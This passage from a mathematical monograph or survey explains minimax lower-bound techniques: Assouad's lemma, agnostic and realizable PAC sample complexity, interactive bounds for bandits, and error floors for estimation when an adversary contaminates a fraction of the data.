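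For their own purposes the loss is harmless. Their monograph, dated November 2026, studies how many samples an agent needs to learn to act in an unknown environment, and uses such lower bounds to judge which algorithms are optimal. One task is to estimate the long-run reward of a fixed strategy to within $\alpha$ from every one of $S$ states, when each step further into the future counts for a factor $\gamma<1$ less. Drawing samples from a simulator and plugging the observed frequencies into the formula for the reward takes about

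$$\frac{S}{(1-\gamma)^3\alpha^2}$$

samples, up to logarithmic factors, and a matching lower bound rules out anything substantially better. The environment itself has on the order of $S^2$ unknown transition probabilities. For fixed $\gamma$ and $\alpha$, the number of samples grows only like $S$, so the agent can evaluate the strategy with far too little data to learn the environment.

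## Assouad's method: many small yes-or-no questions

To use Fano's inequality on the Gaussian mean, we had to discard most corners of the cube because neighbouring corners are too close together. Patrice Assouad's 1983 method keeps all $2^d$ of them. It gives a lower bound on how many of the corner's coordinates the statistician gets wrong, rather than on the probability that she chooses the wrong corner. Each coordinate is a yes-or-no question, and Le Cam's two-point bound limits how well she can answer it.

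### The lemma and its proof

Index the candidates $\theta_v$ by strings $v$ of $d$ signs, each $+1$ or $-1$, and let $P_v$ be the distribution of the whole sample under $\theta_v$. Two strings are neighbours if they differ in exactly one place. The lemma has two conditions:

- **The loss splits over the signs.** From any estimate $\hat\theta$ we can read off a string $\hat v$ such that, for every $v$, the loss $\ell(\hat\theta,\theta_v)$ is at least $w$ times the number of places where $\hat v$ and $v$ differ.
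- **Neighbours look alike.** $\mathrm{TV}(P_v,P_{v'})\le t$ whenever $v$ and $v'$ are neighbours.

Then

$$R^*\ \ge\ \frac{w\,d}{2}\,(1-t).$$

*Transfer Learning in High-Dimensional Clustering* (2026) proves this form of the lemma by first drawing $v$ uniformly at random. The worst-case risk is at least the average risk, which is at least $w\sum_j\mathbb{P}(\hat v_j\ne v_j)$. For each place $j$, half of the strings have $+1$ there. Let $P_{+j}$ be the equal mixture of their distributions and $P_{-j}$ the equal mixture of the rest. Guessing $v_j$ is a test between these two mixtures, so the guess is wrong with probability at least $\frac12(1-\mathrm{TV}(P_{+j},P_{-j}))$.

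To compare the two mixtures, we pair each string that has $+1$ in place $j$ with the neighbour that has $-1$ there. The probability of any event under a mixture is an average, so the gap between the mixtures is at most the average gap within the pairs, which is at most $t$. Summing over the $d$ places finishes the proof.

Kamalaruban and Williamson (2018), in *Minimax Lower Bounds for Cost Sensitive Classification*, describe the lemma as relating the difficulty of estimating the whole string to the difficulty of estimating each bit when all the other bits are known. Assuming the other bits are known does not weaken the lower bound in the Gaussian problem, because the other coordinates carry no information about the $j$-th.

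### The running example again

Suppose $\sigma=1$, the data are clean, and each coordinate of the mean is either $+1/(2\sqrt n)$ or $-1/(2\sqrt n)$. Let $\hat v_j$ be the sign of the $j$-th coordinate of the estimate. If this sign is wrong, the estimated and true coordinates are on opposite sides of zero, so the squared error in that coordinate is at least $w = 1/(4n)$.

Neighbours differ by $1/\sqrt n$ in one coordinate. The KL divergence of the sample is $n\cdot(1/n)/2=1/2$, and Pinsker's inequality gives $t=1/2$. Hence

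$$R^*\ \ge\ \frac d2\cdot\frac1{4n}\cdot\frac12\ =\ \frac{d}{16n}.$$

Krishnamurthy's *Lecture 21* (2017) has a bound of $1/(16n)$ in one dimension from the same two points, so the lemma multiplies the two-point bound by $d$. With $d=100$ and $n=10{,}000$, the result is 0.000625, five times the better Fano bound of $d/(80n)$.

That factor of five is the product of 2.5, from the size of the cube, and 2, from how the proofs count errors. The squared side is $1/n$ here and was $0.4/n$ in the Fano proof, which had to keep the information below half of $\log M$. For a cube of side $a$, the Fano proof counts a loss of $a^2d/16$ for a wrong guess, and a wrong guess happens half the time, which gives $a^2d/32$. Assouad's proof counts a loss of $a^2/4$ for each wrong coordinate, and each of the $d$ coordinates is wrong at least a quarter of the time, which gives $a^2d/16$.

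The constant $1/16$ can also be improved. *Minimax Rates for imperfect Physics-Informed Regression* (2026) raises it to $2/27$ by setting the points $4/(3\sqrt n)$ apart, the best distance when using Pinsker's inequality. If we compute the total variation distance exactly and use the best separation, about $2.4/\sqrt n$, the constant becomes 0.166, the same as in the two-point bound. The lower bound is then a factor of six below the true risk in every dimension.

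Assouad's lemma also shortens the proof of the smooth regression bound. Each grid cell either holds a bump or doesn't, which is already one bit, so the lemma gives the same rate without the Gilbert–Varshamov step. Kim's *Minimax lower bounds I* uses this kind of construction for smooth density estimation.

### Classification with noisy labels

The VC dimension $d$ of a class of classifiers is the size of the largest set of points that the class shatters, meaning that it can label them in all $2^d$ ways. These labelings correspond to the corners of a $d$-dimensional cube, so they can serve as the cube in Assouad's method. In the agnostic setting, the class need not contain a perfect classifier, and the loss is the excess error, which is the learner's error rate minus that of the best classifier in the class.

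The construction gives each of $d$ shattered points $x_1,\dots,x_d$ probability $1/d$, and the label at $x_j$ is $+1$ with probability $(1+v_jb)/2$. For small $b$ the labels are nearly fair coin tosses, with a slight bias towards $v_j$. The best classifier predicts $v_j$ at $x_j$ and is wrong there with probability $(1-b)/2$, while a classifier that predicts $-v_j$ is wrong with probability $(1+b)/2$. These probabilities differ by $b$ and $x_j$ has probability $1/d$, so each point where a classifier predicts $-v_j$ adds $w=b/d$ to its excess error.

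Neighbouring distributions differ only in the labels at one point, which appears about $n/d$ times in the sample. The KL divergence between the two labels is $b\log\frac{1+b}{1-b}$, at most $2.2\,b^2$ for $b\le1/2$, and for the whole sample it is at most $2.2\,nb^2/d$. With $b=\frac12\sqrt{d/n}$ and $n\ge d$, this is at most 0.55. Pinsker's inequality gives $t\le0.525$, and the lemma says that on some distribution

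$$\mathbb{E}[\text{excess error}]\ \ge\ \frac b2(1-t)\ \ge\ 0.118\sqrt{\frac dn}.$$

To reach a target accuracy $\alpha$, a learner therefore needs at least about $0.014\,d/\alpha^2$ examples. For $d=100$ and $\alpha=0.01$ that is 14,000.

Kontorovich and Pinelis (2016), in *Exact Lower Bounds for the Agnostic Probably-Approximately-Correct (PAC) Machine Learning Model*, work directly with the binomial distribution of the labels instead of using Pinsker's inequality. Their constant tends to 0.16997 as $n/d$ grows, and no larger one holds for every class of VC dimension $d$. It raises the sample-size bound from 14,000 to about 29,000. The best constants they found in earlier work implied only 0.00087, nearly 200 times less. They also found an error in the calculation behind one textbook's much larger constant. Choosing the classifier with the fewest mistakes on the sample matches the lower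 bound up to a constant factor, so the agnostic sample complexity is of order $d/\alpha^2$.

*Hedging on the Frontier* (2026) applies the same construction to learners that output a weighted blend of classifiers. Blending doesn't help, because the excess error of a blend is the weighted average of its classifiers' excess errors.

### When some classifier is perfect

In the realizable setting, some classifier in the class makes no mistakes. The labels then have no noise, so seeing $x_j$ once reveals its label, and the learner can be unsure only about points she has never seen. The construction therefore makes most of the points rare.

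Let $x_1$ be an anchor that always has label $+1$ and carries almost all of the probability. Each of the other $d-1$ points has probability $\tau=1/(n+1)$ and label $v_j$, which requires $n\ge d-2$. Most examples then land on the anchor and give no information about the labels $v_j$. If the $n$ examples were instead spread evenly over the $d$ points, the learner would soon see every point.

A wrong label on a rare point costs $w=\tau$. If the sample misses $x_j$, the two neighbouring distributions produce the same data, and if it contains $x_j$, the label gives the answer away. The total variation distance is therefore exactly the probability of seeing the point, $1-(1-\tau)^n$. Since $(1-\tau)^n\ge1/e$ for this choice of $\tau$,

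$$\mathbb{E}[\text{error}]\ \ge\ \frac{(d-1)\,\tau}{2}(1-\tau)^n\ \ge\ \frac{d-1}{2e\,(n+1)}.$$

With $d=100$ and $\alpha=0.01$, the learner needs at least 1,820 examples, and in general the number is of order $d/\alpha$. *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning* (2024) reports that matching upper bounds are known for this case.

The two constructions can be combined by putting a total probability $q$ on $d$ rare points with biased labels and the rest on the anchor. Each rare point then appears about $nq/d$ times in the sample, so the largest bias the learner cannot reliably detect is $b\asymp\sqrt{d/(nq)}$. The excess error is therefore of order $qb\asymp\sqrt{qd/n}$, and the best classifier has an error rate $L^*$ of about $q/2$. *Optimistic Rates for Multiclass PAC Learning* (2026) does this for more than two labels, using a version of the lemma in which each place takes several values instead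 of two.

Leaving out the terms for the confidence level, the excess error that every learner must suffer is then of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{L^*d}{n}}+\frac dn.$$

No learner was known to match this for every $L^*$ until August 2026, when *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) gave one. If $d=100$, $n=1{,}000{,}000$ and the best classifier errs 1% of the time, the first term is 0.001, whereas the cruder rate $\sqrt{d/n}$ gives 0.01. But the paper's guarantee has a constant of $2\cdot10^8$, so for $d=100$ it is vacuous until $n$ exceeds 20 billion, which makes it too loose for planning a data set.

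### What each method requires

*Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam* (Yu, 1997) is the classic comparison of the three methods and connects Assouad's method to each of the other two.

| Method | Candidates | Quantity to bound | Best bound so far for the Gaussian mean, $\sigma=1$ | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Le Cam | two, or two mixtures | total variation | $0.166/n$ | misses the dimension |
| Fano | a packing of any shape | mutual information | $d/(80n)$ | useless for two candidates; suffers from loose information bounds |
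| Assouad | a full cube | total variation between neighbours | $0.166\,d/n$ | the loss must split over coordinates |

Assouad's condition on the loss can fail even for the Gaussian mean, for example when the error is measured by the worst coordinate instead of the sum of squares. One wrong coordinate can then produce as much error as a hundred, so we can guarantee only $1/d$ of that error per wrong sign. The factor $d$ cancels, and the lemma gives an error of order $1/\sqrt n$. The true rate is $\sqrt{\log d/n}$, as lecture notes from the Indian Institute of Science, *lecture 29*, point out. Fano's method recovers it from $d$ candidates that each have a single non-zero coordinate. Assouad's method also requires all $2^d$ combinations of signs to belong to the class, and these candidates don't form such a cube.

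Fano's method gives no useful bound when the problem has only two answers. Scarlett (2024), in *An Introduction to Statistical Lower Bounds for Estimation and Learning*, gives the example of testing whether somebody has hidden a clique, a group of nodes that are all connected to each other, in a random network. The test is easy if the clique's location is known, so Le Cam's method with two single candidates also gives a weak bound. Using a mixture over all possible locations instead, Le Cam's method shows that in a network of $N$ nodes no test is reliable until the clique has roughly $2\log_2N$ members.

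A crude information bound can also make the argument fail. In the rare-points construction, one neighbour gives probability zero to a label that the other always produces. The pairwise KL divergence is therefore infinite, however rare the point, and the usual bound on the information is useless. The total variation distance, however, is at most 0.64. Fano's method still works if one compares each candidate with a reference distribution that has random labels, instead of comparing the candidates in pairs.

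### Learners that choose their own data

In all of these problems, the learner does not affect the distribution of the sample. But an agent that learns by trial and error affects its own data, so the amount of information in the data depends on the algorithm. In a small example from Scarlett, 99 of 100 coins are fair and one lands heads 60% of the time. The learner chooses which coin to flip next and must name the biased one after $n$ flips.

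Imagine first that all the coins are fair. Averaged over the hundred possible answers, the learner then names the supposedly biased coin with probability $1/100$. The real data differ from these imaginary data only in the flips of the biased coin. Each such flip contributes 0.0204 to the KL divergence, and averaged over the possible positions the biased coin gets $n/100$ flips. By Pinsker's inequality, the chance of success is at most

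$$\frac1{100}+\sqrt{\frac{0.0102\,n}{100}},$$

so succeeding half the time takes at least about 2,350 flips.

Chen, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction*, turn this device into a general theorem. Draw the true environment from a prior, and let $P$ be the distribution of everything the algorithm does and sees in it. Pick any reference distribution $Q$ for the same record. They call data from $Q$ "ghost data", since the data have no connection with the true environment. Let $p_0$ be the probability that the loss is below a level $\Delta$ on ghost data. If, for some divergence $D$ and some $\delta\le1-p_0$,

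$$\text{average of } D(P\,\|\,Q)\ <\ D\big(\mathrm{Bern}(1-\delta)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(p_0)\big),$$

where $\mathrm{Bern}(p)$ is a coin with heads probability $p$, then on real data the loss is at least $\Delta$ with probability at least $\delta$. The proof reduces the record to one bit, success or failure. Processing data can't increase a divergence, so if real and ghost data are close, the success probabilities must be close as well.

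The older methods correspond to different choices:

- KL divergence, a packing, and the mixture of all candidates as $Q$ make $p_0\le1/M$ and give Fano's method.
- Total variation and two candidates or mixtures make $p_0\le1/2$ and give Le Cam's, with $\delta=\frac12(1-\mathrm{TV})$. Using this once per coordinate gives Assouad's lemma.
- Hellinger distance, another measure of how different two distributions are, gives the bounds based on the Decision-Estimation Coefficient, which Foster and co-authors had introduced to measure how hard it is to explore an unknown environment.

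The last of these had a gap for linear bandits, where the learner repeatedly picks a vector of length at most 1 in $d$ dimensions and the reward is its inner product with a hidden vector, plus noise. After $T$ rounds, the exploration-based lower bound on the learner's shortfall is of order $\sqrt{d/T}$, but the true rate is $d/\sqrt T$. Chen and colleagues recover the missing factor of $\sqrt d$, which they attribute to the difficulty of estimation, by bounding the information any algorithm can gather over all $T$ rounds.

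They also characterize which bandit problems are learnable at all. The fractional covering number is one over the highest probability of picking a near-optimal action that a single distribution over actions can guarantee in every environment. Under a mild condition on the noise, a bandit problem is learnable in finitely many rounds exactly when this number is finite at every accuracy level. The number of rounds needed lies between the logarithm of the covering number and a polynomial in it, which is a wide range. In the coin problem, the covering number is 100, and the flips required grow in proportion to the covering number rather than its logarithm.

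Several successors change what the bound measures. Bongole, Oechtering and Skoglund (2026), in *Generalizing the Fano inequality further*, replace the success bit with a coin toss whose probability of heads can be any function of the loss that takes values between 0 and 1. This gives lower bounds on the average loss over the worst few per cent of outcomes, for a fixed prior over environments. *Minimax Quantile Lower Bounds for Interactive Statistical Decision Making with Privacy* (2026) gives bounds that depend explicitly on the failure probability and also cover private data. *Decision Making in Changing Environments* (2025) extends the exploration-based theory to environments that change while the agent learns.

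*Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) gives an interactive version of Assouad's lemma, in which the learner decides how to divide a limited number of queries among language models that score answers. The test for each bit then depends on how often, on average, the learner sampled the source that could reveal it.

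## Corrupted training data: why an error floor survives unlimited data

The lower bounds for clean data shrink as the sample grows, because any two fixed distributions can be distinguished with enough data. But if two clean distributions are close enough, an adversary who corrupts part of the data can make the observed data follow exactly the same distribution in both cases. More observations then don't help determine which clean distribution the data came from.

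### Making two distributions match

Suppose again that a coin is either fair or lands heads 60% of the time, and that a Huber adversary mixes tosses of its own choice into the record. Making the fair coin look like a clean 60% coin took $\varepsilon=0.2$, but $\varepsilon=1/11$ is enough if the adversary can move both coins towards each other. If the coin is fair, the adversary adds heads, and the probability of heads becomes $\frac{10}{11}\cdot0.5+\frac1{11}=\frac6{11}$. If it is the 60% coin, the adversary adds tails, and the probability of heads becomes $\frac{10}{11}\cdot0.6=\frac6{11}$. Either way, the statistician sees a coin that lands heads about 54.5% of the time.

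The general construction adds to each distribution what the other has in excess. Let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the densities of $P_0$ and $P_1$, let $t=\mathrm{TV}(P_0,P_1)$, and write $(x)_+$ for $x$ when it is positive and zero otherwise. The contaminating densities are

$$q_0=\frac{(p_1-p_0)_+}{t},\qquad q_1=\frac{(p_0-p_1)_+}{t}.$$

Each integrates to one, because the area by which either density exceeds the other is exactly $t$. Now suppose that $t=\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$, so that $\varepsilon/t=1-\varepsilon$. Then

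$$(1-\varepsilon)\,p_0+\varepsilon\,q_0=(1-\varepsilon)\big[p_0+(p_1-p_0)_+\big]=(1-\varepsilon)\max(p_0,p_1),$$

and the same calculation for $p_1$ and $q_1$ ends in the same expression. For the coins $t=0.1$, which gives $\varepsilon=1/11$.

If $t$ is smaller than $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$, the adversary needs only part of its share for the match and can fill the rest with draws from the clean distribution. So a match exists whenever

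$$\mathrm{TV}(P_0,P_1)\le\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

Since the observations are independent, if one observation has the same distribution in both cases, then so do $n$ observations and any estimate computed from them. For any estimate $a$, the squared distances from $a$ to $\theta_0$ and to $\theta_1$ sum to at least $\frac12\|\theta_0-\theta_1\|^2$, so the expected squared error is at least $\frac14\|\theta_0-\theta_1\|^2$ in at least one of the two cases, for every $n$.

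The threshold $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$ is exact. Let $A$ be the set where $p_0>p_1$, so that $P_0(A)-P_1(A)=t$. After contamination, $A$ has probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)P_0(A)$ if the true distribution is $P_0$, and at most $(1-\varepsilon)P_1(A)+\varepsilon$ if it is $P_1$. The first bound exceeds the second exactly when $t>\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$, and then the share of observations that fall in $A$ eventually reveals which distribution is true.

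That test requires knowing $\varepsilon$, which nobody can estimate when the outliers may have any distribution, including the clean one. In their general theory of Huber contamination, Chen and colleagues therefore analyse a test that doesn't use $\varepsilon$. It picks the hypothesis under which the probability of $A$ is closer to the observed share of observations in $A$. When $t>2\varepsilon$, its two error probabilities add up to at most $4e^{-n(t-2\varepsilon)^2/2}$. For two Gaussians whose means are one standard deviation apart, $t=0.383$, and with 10% contamination 359 observations bring that total below 1%. The classical likelihood ratio test has no such guarantee, because a single extreme observation can determine its result.

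### The modulus of continuity

How much error the adversary can force depends on how different two parameters can be while their distributions stay within the threshold. The modulus of continuity measures this:

$$\omega(\varepsilon)=\sup\Big\{\ell(\theta_0,\theta_1):\ \mathrm{TV}(P_{\theta_0},P_{\theta_1})\le\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\Big\}.$$

In calculus, a modulus of continuity bounds how much a function's output can change when its input changes by a given amount. Here the input is the distribution of the data and the output is the parameter. This use of the modulus goes back to David Donoho and Richard Liu's 1991 work on "geometrizing" rates of convergence. They studied clean data, where the relevant distance between distributions shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ and the modulus shrinks with it. Under contamination the distance stays at about $\varepsilon$, so the modulus does not depend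 on $n$.

Chen and colleagues, in their paper on covariance matrices, combine this floor with the lower bound for clean data. Suppose that without contamination every estimator suffers a loss of at least $R(0)$, with some constant probability, on some member of the class. Then under Huber contamination the same holds, up to constants, for a loss of

$$R(0)\ \vee\ \omega(\varepsilon).$$

The lower bound is the larger of the errors the adversary can force with two strategies. It can supply clean data, which leaves the statistician with the original problem, or it can corrupt the data to make two parameters indistinguishable, choosing the pair that forces the largest error. The theorem covers any parametric family and any loss that behaves roughly like a distance. Someone who already knows the rate for clean data only has to find one pair that forces a large error under corruption.

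### A Gaussian mean with a tenth of the data corrupted

For two Gaussians with common variance $\sigma^2$ and means a distance $\Delta$ apart,

$$\mathrm{TV}=2\Phi\Big(\frac{\Delta}{2\sigma}\Big)-1,$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian falls below $x$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ the adversary can hide a total variation distance of $0.1/0.9=0.111$. Solving $\Phi(\Delta/2\sigma)=0.556$ gives $\Delta=0.28\sigma$. Every estimate therefore misses one of the two means by at least $0.14\sigma$, and the worst-case expected squared error is at least $0.0195\sigma^2$. The average of 51 clean observations does about as well. Beyond that point, in the worst case, an unlimited supply of data with 10% corruption has nothing to add.

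The contamination that achieves this looks like ordinary data. Its density is proportional to the difference between two overlapping bell curves, so just over half of it lies within $1.2\sigma$ of the midpoint between the means, and about 1% lies more than $3\sigma$ away. Discarding extreme values therefore removes almost none of it.

For small $\varepsilon$ the unavoidable error is about $\sqrt{\pi/2}\,\varepsilon\sigma\approx1.25\,\varepsilon\sigma$. In one dimension with unlimited data, the lower bound is exact because the median attains it. A Huber adversary shifts the median most by putting all its outliers on one side, which moves it to the point $x$ where $(1-\varepsilon)\Phi(x/\sigma)=\frac12$. At $\varepsilon=0.1$ this gives $x=0.14\sigma$, matching the lower bound. By comparison, the two-point complexity bound was too small by a factor of six.

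Using only two hypotheses weakens the complexity term because it misses the dependence on dimension, but it loses almost nothing for the error floor. The total variation distance between the two Gaussians depends only on how far apart their means are, so the adversary can hide the same distance in any dimension. *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* gives an algorithm whose error, in any dimension and for small $\varepsilon$, comes arbitrarily close to $\sqrt2$ times the two-point bound, even when the adversary adds points after seeing the clean ones. A better set of hypotheses could therefore raise the floor by at most that factor.

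### Heavier tails, higher floors

The Gaussian calculation assumes that the statistician knows the exact shape of the clean distribution. Suppose instead that they know only that its variance is at most $\sigma^2$. Consider a clean distribution that produces 0 with probability $1-q$ and a large value $a$ with probability $q$, and a second one with $-a$ in place of $a$. Their means are $qa$ and $-qa$, and their total variation distance is $q$. The adversary makes them look the same by adding $-a$ values to the first and $a$ values to the second, so that the observed data contain both in either case.

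A variance of $\sigma^2$ allows $a=\sigma/\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ the adversary can afford $q=1/9$. The spikes then sit at $\pm3.18\sigma$ and the means at $\pm0.35\sigma$, so every estimator errs by at least $0.35\sigma$ on one of the two, compared with $0.14\sigma$ for Gaussians. In general the squared error is at least

$$(qa)^2=\frac{q}{1-q}\,\sigma^2=\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,\sigma^2.$$

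This floor is of order $\varepsilon$, whereas the Gaussian floor is of order $\varepsilon^2$. At 1% contamination it is $0.0102\sigma^2$, 64 times the Gaussian value. One of the two spikes is genuine and pulls the mean towards it, and the other is fake, but nothing in the data shows which is which.

The error floor depends on how far out a genuine spike may lie, which in turn depends on the assumption about the tails. If the fourth moment is bounded, a share $q$ of the data can lie at a distance of order $\sigma q^{-1/4}$. If the distribution is sub-Gaussian, meaning that its tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's up to constants but its shape is otherwise unknown, the limit is about $\sigma\sqrt{\log(1/q)}$. Multiplying the distance by $q$ gives the shift in the mean.

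| What the statistician knows about the clean data | Distance of a genuine share $\varepsilon$ | Floor in squared error, $\sigma=1$ | At $\varepsilon=0.01$, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded variance | $\varepsilon^{-1/2}$ | $\varepsilon$ | 0.01 |
| Bounded fourth moment | $\varepsilon^{-1/4}$ | $\varepsilon^{3/2}$ | 0.001 |
| Sub-Gaussian tails | $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$ | $\varepsilon^2\log(1/\varepsilon)$ | 0.0005 |
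| Exactly Gaussian | no spike possible | $\varepsilon^2$ | 0.0001 |

*Robustly Learning a Gaussian* confirms that the sub-Gaussian entry gives the best possible rate, even in one dimension. Its Gaussian guarantee also extends to sub-Gaussian distributions that are symmetric and smooth near their mean, because the median reliably estimates the mean for these distributions. So the extra logarithm is needed when we don't know that the clean data are symmetric, or at least that their median and mean agree.

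### A different loss, a different floor

The error floor depends on the loss as much as on the tails. The white-noise model, an idealized form of regression, shows this with the noise distribution held fixed. The learner gets $n$ observations, each a complete noisy record of an unknown function $f$ on the interval from 0 to 1. The total variation distance between the records of two functions follows the same formula as for Gaussian means, with $\Delta$ equal to the square root of the integrated squared difference between the functions and $\sigma=1$. If the loss is the integrated squared difference, the floor is again of order $\varepsilon^2$.

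Now let the loss be the square of the largest error at any point. The adversary prefers a pair of functions that differ in a tall, narrow bump, since a narrow bump has little effect on the integral. If $f$ has smoothness $\beta$, a bump of width $h$ can be about $h^\beta$ high, and the square root of its integrated square is about $h^{\beta+1/2}$. The adversary can hide it if this is of order $\varepsilon$, so $h\asymp\varepsilon^{2/(2\beta+1)}$, and the squared height is

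$$h^{2\beta}\asymp\varepsilon^{\frac{4\beta}{2\beta+1}}.$$

If we ignore constants, the floor at $\varepsilon=0.01$ is 0.0022 for $\beta=1$ and 0.0006 for $\beta=2$, compared with 0.0001 for the integrated error. The exponent approaches 2 as the functions become smoother, because smoothness limits narrow bumps. Chen and colleagues prove this floor and a matching upper bound for $\varepsilon<1/4$.

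A floor can also depend on how strongly the parameter affects the data. Suppose Gaussian data have variance 1 in every direction but one, where the variance is $1+\lambda$, and the task is to find that direction. When $\lambda$ is small, rotating the direction hardly changes the distribution, so the adversary can hide a large rotation. Chen and colleagues prove a floor of order $(\varepsilon/\lambda)^2$ for the squared error, capped at the largest error the loss allows. With 1% contamination and $\lambda=0.1$, $(\varepsilon/\lambda)^2$ is 0.01, a hundred times $\varepsilon^2$, the order of the floor they prove for estimating the covariance matrix.

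### Adversaries that replace points

These floors are for a Huber adversary, but they carry over to strong contamination because a strong adversary with a slightly larger budget can simulate a Huber sample by replacing randomly chosen points with outliers. With $n=10{,}000$ and a budget of 1,000 replacements, an adversary simulating 9% contamination needs 900 replacements on average, with a standard deviation of 29, and exceeds the budget in fewer than one in a thousand samples. A lower bound for Huber contamination at 9% is therefore also a lower bound for strong contamination at 10%, apart from that small probability.

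There is also a direct proof, which uses a standard fact about total variation. If $\mathrm{TV}(P_0,P_1)=t$, we can draw a pair $(U,V)$, with $U$ from $P_0$ and $V$ from $P_1$, so that $U$ and $V$ differ with probability $t$. Li and Neykov (2026) use this fact in *Minimaxity in Robust Nonparametric Regression* as follows.

1. Choose two candidates with $t\le\varepsilon/4$ and imagine $n$ independent pairs drawn in this way.
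2. If $P_0$ is the truth, the adversary does nothing, and the statistician sees the $U$s.
3. If $P_1$ is the truth, the clean sample consists of the $V$s. The adversary draws matching $U$s and replaces every $V$ that differs from its partner, provided there are at most $\varepsilon n$ of them.
4. On average at most $\varepsilon n/4$ points differ, so by Markov's inequality the budget is too small at most a quarter of the time. The total variation distance between the two observed samples is then at most $1/4$, and Le Cam's two-point bound applies.

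The steps are simple, but they weaken the constant. For Gaussian noise, Li and Neykov get a lower bound of $\sigma^2\varepsilon^2/96$. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, this is about 190 times smaller than the $0.0195\sigma^2$ from the exact match.

The true floor rises instead, because replacing a point both deletes one and adds one. An adversary who rewrites one toss in twenty can make the 60% coin and the fair coin both show heads 55% of the time, by turning heads into tails for the first and tails into heads for the second. So in large samples a strong adversary can hide a total variation distance of nearly $2\varepsilon$, while a Huber adversary can hide $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$. For the Gaussian mean with $\varepsilon=0.1$, the unavoidable error rises from $0.14\sigma$ under the Huber adversary to $0.25\sigma$ under the strong one.

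When the modulus grows like a power of $\varepsilon$, as in all the examples above, nearly doubling the allowed distance changes only the constant. But a lower bound for strong contamination doesn't automatically hold for Huber's model. Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads 60% of the time, and $\varepsilon=0.06$. A Huber adversary can raise the fair coin's share of heads to at most 53% and lower the biased coin's only to 56.4%, so we can always tell which coin it is with enough tosses. A strong adversary can make the share 55% in both cases, which makes the coins impossible to tell apart however many tosses we see.

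### Regression with corrupted pairs

Li and Neykov derive the floor for regression under strong contamination. The clean data are pairs $(X_i,Y_i)$ with $Y_i=f(X_i)$ plus noise, and the adversary may replace both the inputs and the responses of up to $\varepsilon n$ pairs. The loss is the squared difference between the estimate and $f$, averaged over the distribution of inputs. The class of functions must be star-shaped, meaning that it contains a centre and the whole line segment from that centre to any other member. Star-shaped classes include all convex classes and some non-convex ones, such as linear functions with few non-zero coefficients.

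Their main theorem assumes that the variance of the noise is at most $\sigma^2$ at every input, and that differences between functions satisfy a moment condition, which holds for instance when the functions are uniformly bounded. For $\varepsilon\le1/64$ and fixed $\sigma$, the minimax rate is then

$$\eta^2\ \vee\ \varepsilon,$$

unless the class is so small that its squared diameter is less than this. Here $\eta$ is the radius at which $n\eta^2$ equals the local entropy, so the complexity term is the one from Fano's method. The bound on the variance has to hold at every input. If only the average variance is bounded, the noise can concentrate exactly where two candidate functions differ, and Li and Neykov give a class for which the error without any adversary then rises from at most order $(\log n)/n$ to at least order $1/\sqrt n$.

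The floor of order $\varepsilon$ comes from the same kind of rare spikes as in mean estimation, which is the special case of constant functions. Take two functions $f_0$ and $f_1$ in the class whose average squared difference is $\varepsilon\sigma^2$. At an input $x$, the response is usually halfway between $f_0(x)$ and $f_1(x)$. With a small probability, of order $(f_1(x)-f_0(x))^2/\sigma^2$, it jumps far from this midpoint in the direction of the true function, by the amount needed to give the right mean. On average at most $\varepsilon n/2$ responses jump. These responses are genuine but look like outliers, and the adversary moves them back to the midpoint. At least half of the time, its budget is large enough to move all of them, and the resulting data are the same whichever function is true.

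The floor also appears with Gaussian noise. In another of their examples, the inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and the class contains functions that are constant up to some point and zero after it. The adversary hides the difference between the zero function and one that equals 1 on the interval from 0 to $\varepsilon/2$. Only about $\varepsilon n/2$ observations fall in that interval, so the adversary can overwrite all of them. The squared distance between the two functions is $\varepsilon/2$, so the floor is again of order $\varepsilon$. In both examples, all the evidence that distinguishes the two functions comes from a few observations.

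For functions of smoothness $\beta$ with Gaussian noise, Li and Neykov's upper bound has a corruption term of order $\varepsilon$, and they don't claim that it is necessary. The matching argument shows that the floor can't be as low as $\varepsilon^2$, at least in one dimension. Each observation is now a single noisy point instead of a full record, and the total variation distance between two functions' data is roughly their average absolute difference. A bump of width $h$ and height $h^\beta$ has an average of about $h^{\beta+1}$. Setting that to $\varepsilon$ gives an average square of

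$$h^{2\beta+1}\asymp\varepsilon^{\frac{2\beta+1}{\beta+1}},$$

which is $\varepsilon^{5/3}$ for $\beta=2$. The true floor for $\beta=2$ therefore lies somewhere between $\varepsilon^{5/3}$ and $\varepsilon$.

Li and Neykov get a lower floor by ruling out concentrated differences. They assume that the noise is sub-Gaussian, and that the difference between any two functions in the class is sub-Gaussian too, on a scale proportional to its typical size. Linear functions of Gaussian inputs qualify, and smooth functions in general do not. For small $\varepsilon$ the floor then lies between

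$$\varepsilon^2\quad\text{and}\quad\varepsilon^2\log^2(e/\varepsilon).$$

At $\varepsilon=0.005$ the two ends differ by a factor of 40. For linear regression with 1,000 coefficients, of which 10 are non-zero, and 100,000 observations, the complexity term is 0.00056, ignoring constants. The floor is 0.005 if the noise has only bounded variance, and somewhere between 0.000025 and 0.001 if it is sub-Gaussian. The complexity term falls inside the sub-Gaussian range, so in that case we can't tell from these bounds whether corruption or sample size limits the learner.

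The gap arises because the lower bound uses only Gaussian noise, while the upper bound must hold for every sub-Gaussian distribution. Li and Neykov leave open whether either logarithm can be removed. Constant functions satisfy all their assumptions, and estimating one is mean estimation, where the spike construction already forces an error of order $\varepsilon^2\log(1/\varepsilon)$ when the shape of the noise is unknown. So any upper bound that covers every class satisfying the assumptions must keep at least one of the two logarithms.

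## Joining the two bounds: where more data stops helping

We now have two lower bounds on the same risk for the Gaussian mean. With clean data, the worst-case squared error of every estimator is at least $\sigma^2d/n$. With corrupted data, an adversary who makes two means indistinguishable forces a squared error of order $\sigma^2\varepsilon^2$ at any sample size. Each proof ignores the other term, but the two bounds are easy to combine.

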